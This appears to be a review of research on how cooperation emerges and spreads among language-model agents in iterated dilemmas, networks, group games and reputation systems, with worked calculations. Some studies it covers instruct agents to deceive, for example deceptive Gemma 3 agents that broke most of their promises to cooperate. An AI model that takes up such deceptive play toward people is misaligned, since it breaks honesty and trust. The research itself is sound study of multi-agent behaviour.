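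| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 6 |

Claude often forgave a defection and often went back to cooperating after defecting itself, while Gemini rarely did either. All three models still cooperated in more than 90% of their moves because most of their opponents cooperated too.

Gemini also adjusted far more to the length of the game than GPT-4o mini did. As the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25% to 75%, Gemini's cooperation rate in the advanced tournaments fell from 85% to 77% to 2%, while GPT-4o mini's rates were 88%, 87% and 96%. In one of its few cooperative moves in the shortest games, Gemini miscalculated that a match would last four rounds on average, rather than 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3, and cooperated to build a relationship that was unlikely to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros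 take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning shaped the decisions.

Each tournament ran only once. The collapse of cooperation in very short games agrees with theory and is too large to be an accident of one run. But a few unusually long or short matches could produce the difference between finishing with two players and finishing with three.

### When copying itself introduces a bias

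A clone in the Moran process is an exact copy, so only selection and chance can change the population. People who copy a successful agent may instead rewrite its prompt, or have a model do so, and the rewriting may favour some traits whether or not they help the agent succeed.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using a simulation that is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each question. When an agent ran out of money, Claude wrote a varied copy of a profitable agent's prompt for its replacement. The agents never learned how the market paid them.

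When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote but not for errors, they wrote about half as much and accuracy fell to 10%. In a control condition, the researchers randomly chose which agents to remove and which prompts to copy, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise when wrong answers cost money. Part of that larger rise may therefore have come from how Claude rewrites prompts rather than from selection.

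The same problem can arise in studies of cooperation. In an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, the better-scoring half of a population survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that cooperation in such a design could rise or fall because of how models rewrite strategies, even if cooperative agents have no advantage.

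### Agents that read each other's programs

Writing strategies as code allows a kind of cooperation that isn't possible in ordinary games. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before it moves. A program could then follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two copies of this program cooperate even in a single-round game. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point instead of 3. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

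*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests whether models understand such code. For each of 239 existing programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

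In the study, agents based on the Kimi K2 model then wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds and could rewrite their programs between matches. Some agents were told to maximise points without deception or exploitation, some to deceive where it helped, and others simply to maximise points. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often, but earned little more than the agents they played. Programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, later programs were simpler and relied more on past moves, as variants of Tit-for-Tat do.

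To work out which goal would spread, the researchers used replicator dynamics. This method treats the population as very large and leaves out the luck that matters so much with 12 players. If a kind makes up a share x of the population, its share changes at the rate

x × (the kind's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, a population of only cooperative agents and one of only deceptive agents. Being able to read an opponent's program therefore did not guarantee cooperation, and the starting mix could determine which goal won. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, agents that simply maximised points took over from every starting mix, so a goal that survives in one dilemma may disappear in another.

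Messages can also reveal a player's intentions, though less reliably than code. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* applied replicator dynamics to Gemma 3 agents with neutral, benevolent and deceptive characters in a game with 10% noise. The researchers recalculated the payoffs from 2,000 random resamples of the games to see how much the outcome depended on the particular games played. Without messages, a fully neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and a fully deceptive one in 26% (both can be stable in the same resample). When agents could send messages, a benevolent population was stable in 70%, and the deceptive character died out.

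Honest agents could use messages to explain accidental defections. The neutral agents' chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners could respond by withholding cooperation. Resampling accounts for variation between games but not between models or character wordings, because all the games used one model and one wording of each character.

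### Why studies rank companies differently

Studies disagree about which company's models cooperate most. The table compares three of them.

| Study | Attitude assigned | Length of game | Most cooperative | Least cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, final tournament | No | Random end | Claude 3 Haiku, with GPT-4o mini almost equal | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Affonso | No | Ten rounds, announced | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 Nano |
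| Zúñiga Bolívar, four newer models | Yes | 1,000 rounds | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Assigning models an attitude changes what a study measures. The first two studies measure how much models cooperate without being told to be aggressive or kind. In the third, every model writes equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and the result depends on which kind earns the most. A model can therefore look cooperative because its aggressive strategies earn little.

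Gemini 3.1 Pro appears more prone to aggression than GPT-5.4 Mini when measured by how often aggressive strategies win, although its aggressive strategies are milder. Under the Default prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in at most 2.5% of their moves. The other strategies punished them, and they earned about 1 point a round and won 2% of runs from a balanced start. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated in 41% of moves with each other and 63% with strategies with other attitudes. They earned about twice as much and won 14% of runs.

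Announcing the last round also affects some models more than others. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in round 10, the last round, while the larger Claude models did not. This explains only a small part of the gap in their overall cooperation rates. If Gemini had cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9, its overall rate would have risen by about 5 points, from 56% to 62%, still well below Claude Opus 4.6's 72%. Knowing when the game would end may also have made Gemini less cooperative in earlier rounds, but testing that would require having the same models play games that end at random.

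Differences between versions explain more of the disagreement. Payne and Alloui-Cros call OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's ruthless, whereas Affonso found that cooperation fell in newer versions of OpenAI's cheaper models and rose in newer versions of Google's. Both studies tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o mini cooperated more in both. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's advanced tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of moves and Gemini in 85%. In Affonso's games, the rates were 50% and 29%. The order reversed only with later versions, when GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6% of moves and Gemini 3 Flash in 57%. The large gap between the two studies' rates must come from the games and opponents, because both studies used the same models.

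The same payoffs can lead to different outcomes under different selection rules. The earlier worked example has four players of each attitude and uses ChatGPT-4o's average payoffs. Under the Moran process, aggression starts at a slight disadvantage and still won 14% of runs. Under Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule, the number of aggressive players would fall from four to three, then to one, then to none. If only the better-scoring half survived, as in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, all four aggressive players would disappear after the first generation. A ranking based on which agents survive therefore depends on how strongly the experiment rewards small differences in score, as well as on how the models play.

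## How network structure and group size affect cooperation

In the Moran process and most of the tournaments described so far, every player meets every other, and a successful strategy can spread to anyone. People and the agents that act for them usually deal with far fewer partners. Researchers represent this with a network in which each player plays only against its neighbours, the players it is linked to.

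### How clusters protect cooperators

Martin Nowak and the theoretical biologist Robert May studied players on a grid. In one version, each player plays a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its eight neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, a defector earns T points against a cooperator, and players otherwise earn nothing. The grid below shows nine cooperators, in bold, surrounded by defectors. Each number is a player's total score when T = 2.

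| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | **3** | **5** | **3** | 4 |
| 6 | **5** | **8** | **5** | 6 |
| 4 | **3** | **5** | **3** | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose every player now copies its highest-scoring neighbour, unless its own score is higher. The cooperators on the edge of the block have neighbours who earned 6 by defecting, but they keep cooperating because their central neighbour earned 8 by cooperating. The defectors outside keep defecting because the best score they can see is a defector's 6. A block of four cooperators would disappear immediately, since its members would earn 3 each and the defectors beside them 4. According to *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026), defectors cannot invade a block at least three players wide and three long even when T is between 5/3 and 8/3. Below 5/3, the block grows.

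This protection depends on how players update. Under the Fermi rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^((own score − neighbour's score)/K)),

where a larger K gives chance a larger role. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) uses both rules on a grid with four neighbours per player. In the example above, with K = 1, each corner cooperator has a 45% chance of switching to defection in the first step, and each cooperator in the middle of a side has a 16% chance. On average the block loses about 2.5 cooperators and gains about 1.5, so it tends to shrink.

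Players might also ignore scores and copy what most of their neighbours did in the last round. In a three-by-three block of cooperators, those at the corners have only three cooperating neighbours out of eight, so they defect in the next round. The cooperators on the sides defect one round later, and the central one defects a round after that.

Many experiments with language models resemble this last case more than the first, because the agents never copy high-scoring agents. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) argues that such agents respond to feedback from their neighbours, so tightly connected groups reinforce whichever behaviour is already common. In the three games where individual and collective interests conflicted, clustered networks amplified the harmful behaviour instead of protecting cooperation.

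An older experiment also found that fixed neighbours did not help. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) placed agents on a ring with two neighbours each, where the benefit of cooperating was six times its cost. Human players cooperate well under these conditions, but GPT-3.5 struggled to sustain cooperation. This does not necessarily contradict the rule by Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues that selection favours cooperators when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the average number of neighbours. The experiment met that condition, but the rule describes populations in which successful strategies spread, and these agents chose their moves from a prompt.

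### Strategies that evolve in three languages

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on several kinds of network. Each agent's strategy was a prompt in English, French or Hindi, and the strategies evolved over 100 generations through selection, replication and mutation.

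Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many links and most have few. It fluctuated widely on the complete network, where every agent is linked to every other, and on the star, where the other agents are linked only to a central one. More cooperation went with higher fitness on most of the other networks, but not on these two. One likely reason is that cooperators can't form a separate cluster on either. On a star, a change in the central agent's strategy also affects every game.

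Strategies in Hindi drifted towards defection, those in French were the most volatile, and those in English kept a balanced mix. The drift in Hindi could mean that defectors earned more in that language, or that GPT-4o tends to make Hindi prompts less cooperative when it rewrites them. The same kind of bias may have affected Pilgrim and colleagues' market simulation. Comparing the languages under random copying would help separate the two explanations for the drift.

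Language can also affect choices when agents do not copy strategies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and a version of ChatGPT played ten rounds of a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60%, then fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. Each model played only 6 to 10 runs, so small differences between the languages could be due to chance.

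### Agents with personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) gave each of 50 agents a fixed personality, one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types. The agents used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a very small model. They chose a separate move for each neighbour, with the usual payoffs. The prompt described the agent's personality, named the neighbour's type, listed their past moves and gave the share of all neighbours who had cooperated in the last round.

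When the agents played in isolated pairs, those with "feeling" personalities cooperated in 76% of moves and those with "thinking" personalities in 22%. Qiu then compared four networks over 20 rounds. In the regular network, every agent has four links. A small-world network starts as a ring of near neighbours, and some links are then redirected at random, here 10% or 50%. Qiu's cooperation rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperated. This is lower than the share of cooperative moves, which is estimated in the table from the published payoffs.

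| Network | Links where both cooperated | Cooperative moves (estimate) | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8% | 67% | 0.090 |
| Small-world, 10% redirected | 45.6% | 65% | 0.343 |
| Small-world, 50% redirected | 36.7% | 58% | 0.138 |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 61% | 0.261 |

Qiu concludes that tight clusters in the regular network protected cooperators, while long-range links in the small-world networks exposed them to exploitation. The last column contradicts this, because the regular network has the lowest clustering coefficient of the four. This coefficient measures how often an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other. A ring in which each agent is linked to its four nearest neighbours would have a coefficient of 0.5, so Qiu's regular network was probably a random one in which every agent had four links. The networks also differ in how unevenly links are distributed among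 agents, which may explain the ranking better.

The differences in cooperation between networks are small compared with the differences between runs. The regular network had the highest cooperation rate with all three random seeds, but that rate ranged from 47.8% to 64.6%. With Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the rates on the regular and small-world networks differed by about one percentage point, and Gemma 3 cooperated most on the scale-free network.

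Two further tests suggest that these agents mostly imitated their neighbours. When Qiu removed the line about what the neighbours had done, cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25%. Removing the record of a pair's own past moves hardly changed the cooperation rate, so the agents showed little sign of reciprocating.

The personalities of hubs had a large effect on cooperation. On a scale-free network, Qiu gave the five agents with the most links a sociable, caring personality, and both agents cooperated on 67.5% of links. This fell to 28.0% when the same five agents had a commanding, goal-driven personality, and was 43.8% when personalities were assigned at random. The order was the same with two other seeds. Some of this effect is direct, because five hubs with ten links each would take part in up to 50 of the network's 96 games. Changing their personalities could therefore change one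 player's behaviour in about half the games, even if no other agent reacted.

### Competition between teams

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested the theory that, in humans, repeated interaction and competition between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. In each tournament, six copies of one model played repeated matches, with neutral names for the moves. One condition had no teams. In another, two teams of three played only against each other. The combined condition kept the teams, but every agent played every other agent, including teammates. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model.

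| Model | No teams | Only against the other team | Teams, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito, which did worst on questions about the game, cooperated most when it faced only the other team.

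The prompts gave agents a different goal in each condition: the highest personal score without teams, the highest group score in matches between teams, and both in the combined condition. A group goal removes the dilemma between teammates because cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total. Two teammates who both cooperate add 6 points, one cooperator and one defector add 5, and two defectors add 2. The extra cooperation may therefore come only from the models following their instructions, rather than from competition making them more cooperative.

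The same problem affects first moves, which agents made without knowing who the opponent was. Qwen3 cooperated on 39% of first moves in the combined condition, compared with 26% to 27% in the others, and Phi-4 on 43% compared with 29%. But in the combined condition, two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an agent had some reason to cooperate with an unidentified opponent. Testing the theory would require giving agents the same goal throughout and changing only whom they met.

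### When experimenters impose the update rule

De Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, used a language model only as an adviser. Each of 40 agents had a propensity to cooperate, which averaged about 55% at the start. In each of 50 steps, Llama 3.3 70B recommended that an agent cooperate or defect and gave a confidence level. The agent then made the same move against all its neighbours, and a formula adjusted its propensity, with a weight of 40% on learning from neighbours, 35% on the agent's own payoff and 25% on the model's advice.

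Little of the lasting change came from the model. For example, if the model recommends cooperation with confidence 0.7 to an agent with a 50% propensity to cooperate and average trust in the model (0.35), the agent's chance of cooperating in that step rises by 0.35 × 0.7 × 50 ≈ 12 percentage points. At the average learning rate of 0.15, the advice raises the agent's propensity to cooperate in later steps by only 0.15 × 0.25 × 12 ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

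The part of the formula based on an agent's own payoff sets a higher cooperation target for agents with higher payoffs, however they earned them. An agent that earns 5 points per neighbour by exploiting cooperators gets a target of 92% cooperation, while one that earns 3 points through mutual cooperation gets 69%. An exploited cooperator gets 17%. Some of the cooperation in this society therefore comes from the formula, not from the model's reasoning or the game's payoffs.

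To measure what the formula added, de Curtò and de Zarzà compared it with a version in which only the model's advice changed an agent's propensity. Over ten random seeds, final cooperation did not differ significantly, averaging 60.8% with the full formula and 59.6% with advice alone. The full formula did produce higher peaks (82.0% compared with 69.8%) and larger swings. In the main run, the program set the propensities of 15% of agents to zero at step 30. Cooperation then fell to 45% and partly recovered under the full formula, but fell by only about 5 points under advice alone. De Curtò and de Zarzà treat the larger response as a sign of adaptability, but the smaller drop could equally count as stability.

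The choice of model did affect cooperation. With the same formula, network and starting population, final cooperation was 60.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, 57.3% with Hermes 4 70B, and 33.8% with both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek and Qwen did worse than the best of three network-based rules without a language model, which reached 49.5% by having agents drift towards their neighbours' average, although De Curtò and de Zarzà write that all four models beat it. Pure imitation of successful neighbours produced the least cooperation, at 11.3%.

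The researchers also ran the full formula once on each of three networks. Cooperation was about 68% on all three just before the shock, and it ended at 59.5% on the small-world network, 54.8% on the random one and 46.0% on the scale-free one. Scale-free networks had the lowest cooperation here but the highest in the ICML study. The studies differ in many ways, but the grid example shows that changing the update rule alone can determine whether clusters survive, so neither ranking is likely to hold for language model agents in general. In the human experiment that *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) recreates, cooperation settled at similar levels on different networks.

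### From pairs to groups

Qiu's agents chose a separate move for each neighbour, so they could punish one without affecting the others. Many real dilemmas can't be split into pairs like this. For example, if hundreds of AI assistants share an online service with limited capacity, each one that limits its use helps all the others a little.

The public goods game models cooperation in groups. Each of n players either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game multiplies the contributions by k and shares them equally among all n players. If c players contribute, each contributor receives kc/n and each free-rider ends up with kc/n + 1, because they also keep their unit.

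With two players and k = 1.5, the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Two contributors get 1.5 each, and two free-riders get 1 each. If only one player contributes, the free-rider gets 1.75 and the contributor gets 0.75. The same conflict exists in any group of n players when k is between 1 and n. Each unit contributed returns k/n to its contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping it, yet everyone is better off if all contribute than if nobody does.

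With k = 2, each player earns 2 points a round if everyone contributes fully and 1 point if no one contributes, whatever the size of the group. A contributor gets back 2/4 = 0.5 for each unit contributed in a group of 4, but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributing fully therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 points a round in the small group and 0.97 in the large one.

Retaliation is also harder in groups. The only way to punish a free-rider is to stop contributing, which hurts everyone else just as much. In a group of 64, one player doing this lowers the free-rider's score by 0.03 points. A serious punishment requires many players to stop contributing together, but if they do so whenever someone defects, a single accidental defection can end cooperation for the whole group. If each player accidentally defects 1% of the time, 96% of rounds in a group of 4 have no accidental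 defections, compared with 53% in a group of 64. Players can instead tolerate a few free-riders, but then each player can free-ride without being punished.

### Hundreds of simulated users

Willis and colleagues studied group size in their 2026 experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each of two attitudes, Selfish and Collective, in each of three games, making 9,216 strategies in all. Every game lasted 20 rounds.

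- In the public goods game, k was 2.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and players who don't contribute also keep 1 point.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock such as a forest. If everyone shows restraint, they take half the stock and it grows back completely. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing remains for the other 19.

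The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, the program repeatedly placed users in random groups of 4 or 64 until everyone had played four games. Each user then looked at one other user and could copy that user's model and attitude, but not the exact strategy. The probability of copying followed the Fermi rule with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, so it was 50% if the two had done equally well and at most 73% if the other had done better. Rare random changes kept every option available. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

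The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare efficiency is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

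In the collective risk game, the simulated users scored 23% in groups of 64, no better than the roughly 24% they would have scored if nobody had ever contributed. In groups of 4, they scored 57%, well above the 14% for universal defection. Universal defection scores above zero because it doesn't produce the lowest total. The total is lowest when a group misses the target by one contributor, because nearly half the players have then contributed without benefit.

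The choice of model explains part of the high welfare in the common pool game. In groups of 4, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the Selfish and Collective attitudes, and Gemini's strategies preserved the stock in small groups even when all of them were Selfish. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only about 50% efficiency even when all of them were Collective. Claude and GPT strategies could still do well in large groups if all were Collective, but imitation led most users away from that attitude. Over 65% of users in the large public goods games, and 80% in the large collective risk games, ended up with GPT and the Selfish attitude.

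### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Within a single group, a free-rider always earns 1 point more per round than a contributor. But groups with many contributors earn more than groups with few, and small random groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective users. If those groups do well enough, Collective users can earn more on average across the population, even though they earn less in mixed groups.

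For players who always contribute, random grouping can't produce this advantage, since each unit returns less than it costs whoever else is in the group. Players who contribute only when others do can gain from it. Suppose a reciprocator contributes in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the round before. In a group of 4 reciprocators, each earns 40 points over 20 rounds. A player who always defects against three reciprocators earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5. In any group that already contains a defector, reciprocating loses 0.5 points compared with defecting. If a share x of the population reciprocates and the rest always defect, reciprocators earn more when

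18.5x³ > 0.5(1 − x³), which gives x > 0.30.

The same calculation for groups of 64 gives

18.03x⁶³ > 0.97(1 − x⁶³), or x > 0.95.

Reciprocity can therefore spread in groups of 4 once 30% of the population reciprocates, but in groups of 64 it needs 95%. The models used more varied strategies than this calculation covers, and many tolerated some free-riders, but it shows how strongly group size can shift the tipping point.

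When each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, lucky groupings should have mattered less, yet welfare in groups of 4 was almost unchanged, at 63%, 57% and 90%. This suggests that Collective users in small groups did well because of their average payoffs rather than because a few users were lucky in whom they met. Changing how strongly payoffs affected imitation altered the results more, but larger groups still carried a greater risk of poor outcomes.

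Because k stayed at 2, larger groups in the public goods game also gave each contributor a smaller return, so the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from that of the lower return. The reciprocator example can. With k = 32, a contributor in a group of 64 would again get back 0.5 of each unit, but the tipping point would fall only from 95% to 89%. For strict reciprocators, then, most of the difficulty comes from needing so many people to cooperate at the same time.

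The results also depend on players being unable to tell who had defected or exchange messages. The prompt stated that the other strategies came from different AI systems with no shared norms or agreed plan. Players couldn't choose partners, exclude a free-rider or build a reputation. The simulated users also switched between models without brand loyalty or switching costs. These conditions fit Willis and colleagues' example of many assistants that share an online service and affect one another only through how much they use it. They fit less well in settings where agents can identify one another.

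## How reputation, gossip and punishment support cooperation

Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger deter defection because the victim will probably play the defector again and can then retaliate. In a large population, a rematch is unlikely. Suppose agents pair up at random each round and the continuation probability is 0.9. Two agents who have just played have a 45% chance of ever meeting again in a population of 12, but less than a 1% chance in a population of 1,000.

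Indirect reciprocity, which means helping someone because of how they have treated others, can replace this missing retaliation. If an agent refuses to help one partner, later partners who know this may refuse to help that agent.

### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. In each round, one player can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. When two players can each give to the other, both earn b − c if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver loses c and the receiver earns b. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that these are the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

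Suppose that players alternate between giving and receiving, always with new partners, and that donors help only those who have never refused anyone. A donor who gives loses c now and receives b in the next round, which happens with probability δ. Giving is therefore worthwhile when δb ≥ c. If the recipient gains twice what the donor loses, δ must be at least 1/2. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that the same condition is enough to sustain giving when players learn about one another only from public reports, as long as the reports are honest. Everyone refusing to give is also an equilibrium, so reputation can support cooperation but does not guarantee it.

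### When a refusal is justified

Image scoring, the simplest way to track reputations, raises a player's score for every act of help and lowers it for every refusal. This penalises players who enforce cooperation. If Ann refuses to help Bob because Bob never helps anyone, Ann's own score falls, and others may then refuse to help her. She could protect her score by helping everybody, but free-riders can easily exploit a population that does this. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, known as the leading eight, that avoid this problem. Under all of them, a player in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing and remain in good standing.

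*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that newer and larger models often judge others by a rule called simple standing, which approves of all help and of refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. But models from the same family, such as Llama or Claude, could use very different rules.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three, where a contribution helps both partners at once. They showed mathematically that under the most robust rules, a player in good standing should contribute when both partners have good reputations and refuse when exactly one has a bad reputation. They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each possible action 50 times. Both models mostly followed image scoring. When the prompt explained that refusing can be acceptable, they approved of it more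 often, mainly when both partners had bad reputations. When only one partner did, they approved of refusing in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that such judges would be too forgiving to keep free-riders out.

### Ten generations of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether societies of agents would develop a rule for judging others without being given one. Each society had 12 agents that all used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Every agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents were donors and could give up any amount, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. Donors and recipients then swapped roles. No two agents met twice, and the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be.

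Before the game, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. Before each donation, the prompt repeated that strategy and listed both agents' resources and a few past donations. If the recipient was A, the donor saw what share of A's resources A had given to B in the previous round, what B had given to C in the round before, and what C had given before that.

At the end of each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Agents who receive in the last round have an advantage, so each generation played the game twice, and every agent received in the last round of one of the two games. A run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

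Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by average final resources. Because donations double, this measure greatly magnifies differences in generosity. The table shows this average if every donor always gives the same share.

| Share given | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Only Claude's societies became more cooperative on average over the generations. In the published charts of individual runs, the scale reaches 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. These gaps exaggerate the differences in generosity because giving 80% instead of 50% makes final resources almost 14 times as large, as the table shows. In each model's best run, the average share given rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

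Runs of the same model also varied widely. Cooperation rose in three of Claude's five runs, where first-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54%. It failed in the other two, which started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity. Five runs are weak evidence for this, since the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting averages one time in ten by chance alone. Several Gemini runs improved at first before collapsing, while all five GPT-4o runs declined.

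Strategies became more elaborate over time, especially Claude's. One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies gave 62% in the first round. After that, it took a weighted average of the donations in the chain (76% on A's, 19% on B's and 5% on C's), added 19 percentage points and capped the result at 89%, with some smaller adjustments. A society of agents using this strategy would soon reach the cap, because each donor gives more than it has seen others give.

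This strategy doesn't excuse an agent for giving little to a stingy partner. Suppose A gave B 30% and C gave 50%. If B had given 80%, the strategy gives A about 60%. If B had given only 10%, A had a good reason to give little, but the strategy gives A less, about 46%. The chain seems to serve as a sample of how generous the society is, rather than as evidence of whether A treated B fairly. Vallinder and Hughes mention this possibility when they discuss why the chain's length mattered. When agents could see only A's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents.

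The rewriting bias that Pilgrim and colleagues warn about may also have raised Claude's donations. In Claude's best run, survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, which suggests that generosity helped agents survive. But Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the rewriting bias from that of selection for generosity.

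### Reputation among newer models

That experiment used models from 2024. *CoopEval* tested reputation with a mix of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It measured welfare on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). Welfare averaged 7% in single-round games and 59% when agents played the same partner repeatedly. It reached only 32% when agents changed partners every round but could see what each new partner had done in the last three rounds.

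Adding information about how the partner's earlier partners had behaved lowered welfare by 9 points, to 23%. This seems to contradict the finding that a longer chain helped Claude and Gemini, but the drop is smaller than the published uncertainties of 14 and 10 points. The experiments also differ, since *CoopEval* mixed models while Vallinder and Hughes tested societies of a single model.

The models punished bad reputations much more consistently than they rewarded good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Partners without a record appear only in the first round, so agents' experience in earlier rounds may explain part of this difference. Even so, agents have little reason to build a good reputation if it brings no better treatment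 than having no record.

### Gossip

In both experiments, the program gave agents an accurate record of their partners' behaviour. Zhu and colleagues tested whether self-interested agents can spread this information themselves. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then sent a message about the donor to the whole community, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Later donors could read all past messages and remembered their own encounters. No pair met more than once. The table shows how often agents helped in the version of the game with no fixed end.

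| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

All eight models helped far more often with gossip than without it. The figures for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points, because each setting had only five runs.

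The agents' written reflections suggest how the messages affected their choices. DeepSeek with thinking on reasoned that helping would earn it a good reputation and that others would then help it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite focused on what it would lose immediately and on the recipient never being able to return the help. Most models praised donors who helped. When a donor refused, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while the chat models mostly commented neutrally.

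Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models cooperate only when it is in their interest. With gossip and no fixed end to the game, reasoning models helped 85% of the time on average and chat models 87%. When the number of rounds was fixed and known, backward induction ruled out cooperation, and the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. Reasoning models also responded more strongly when the researchers changed how much future rewards counted.

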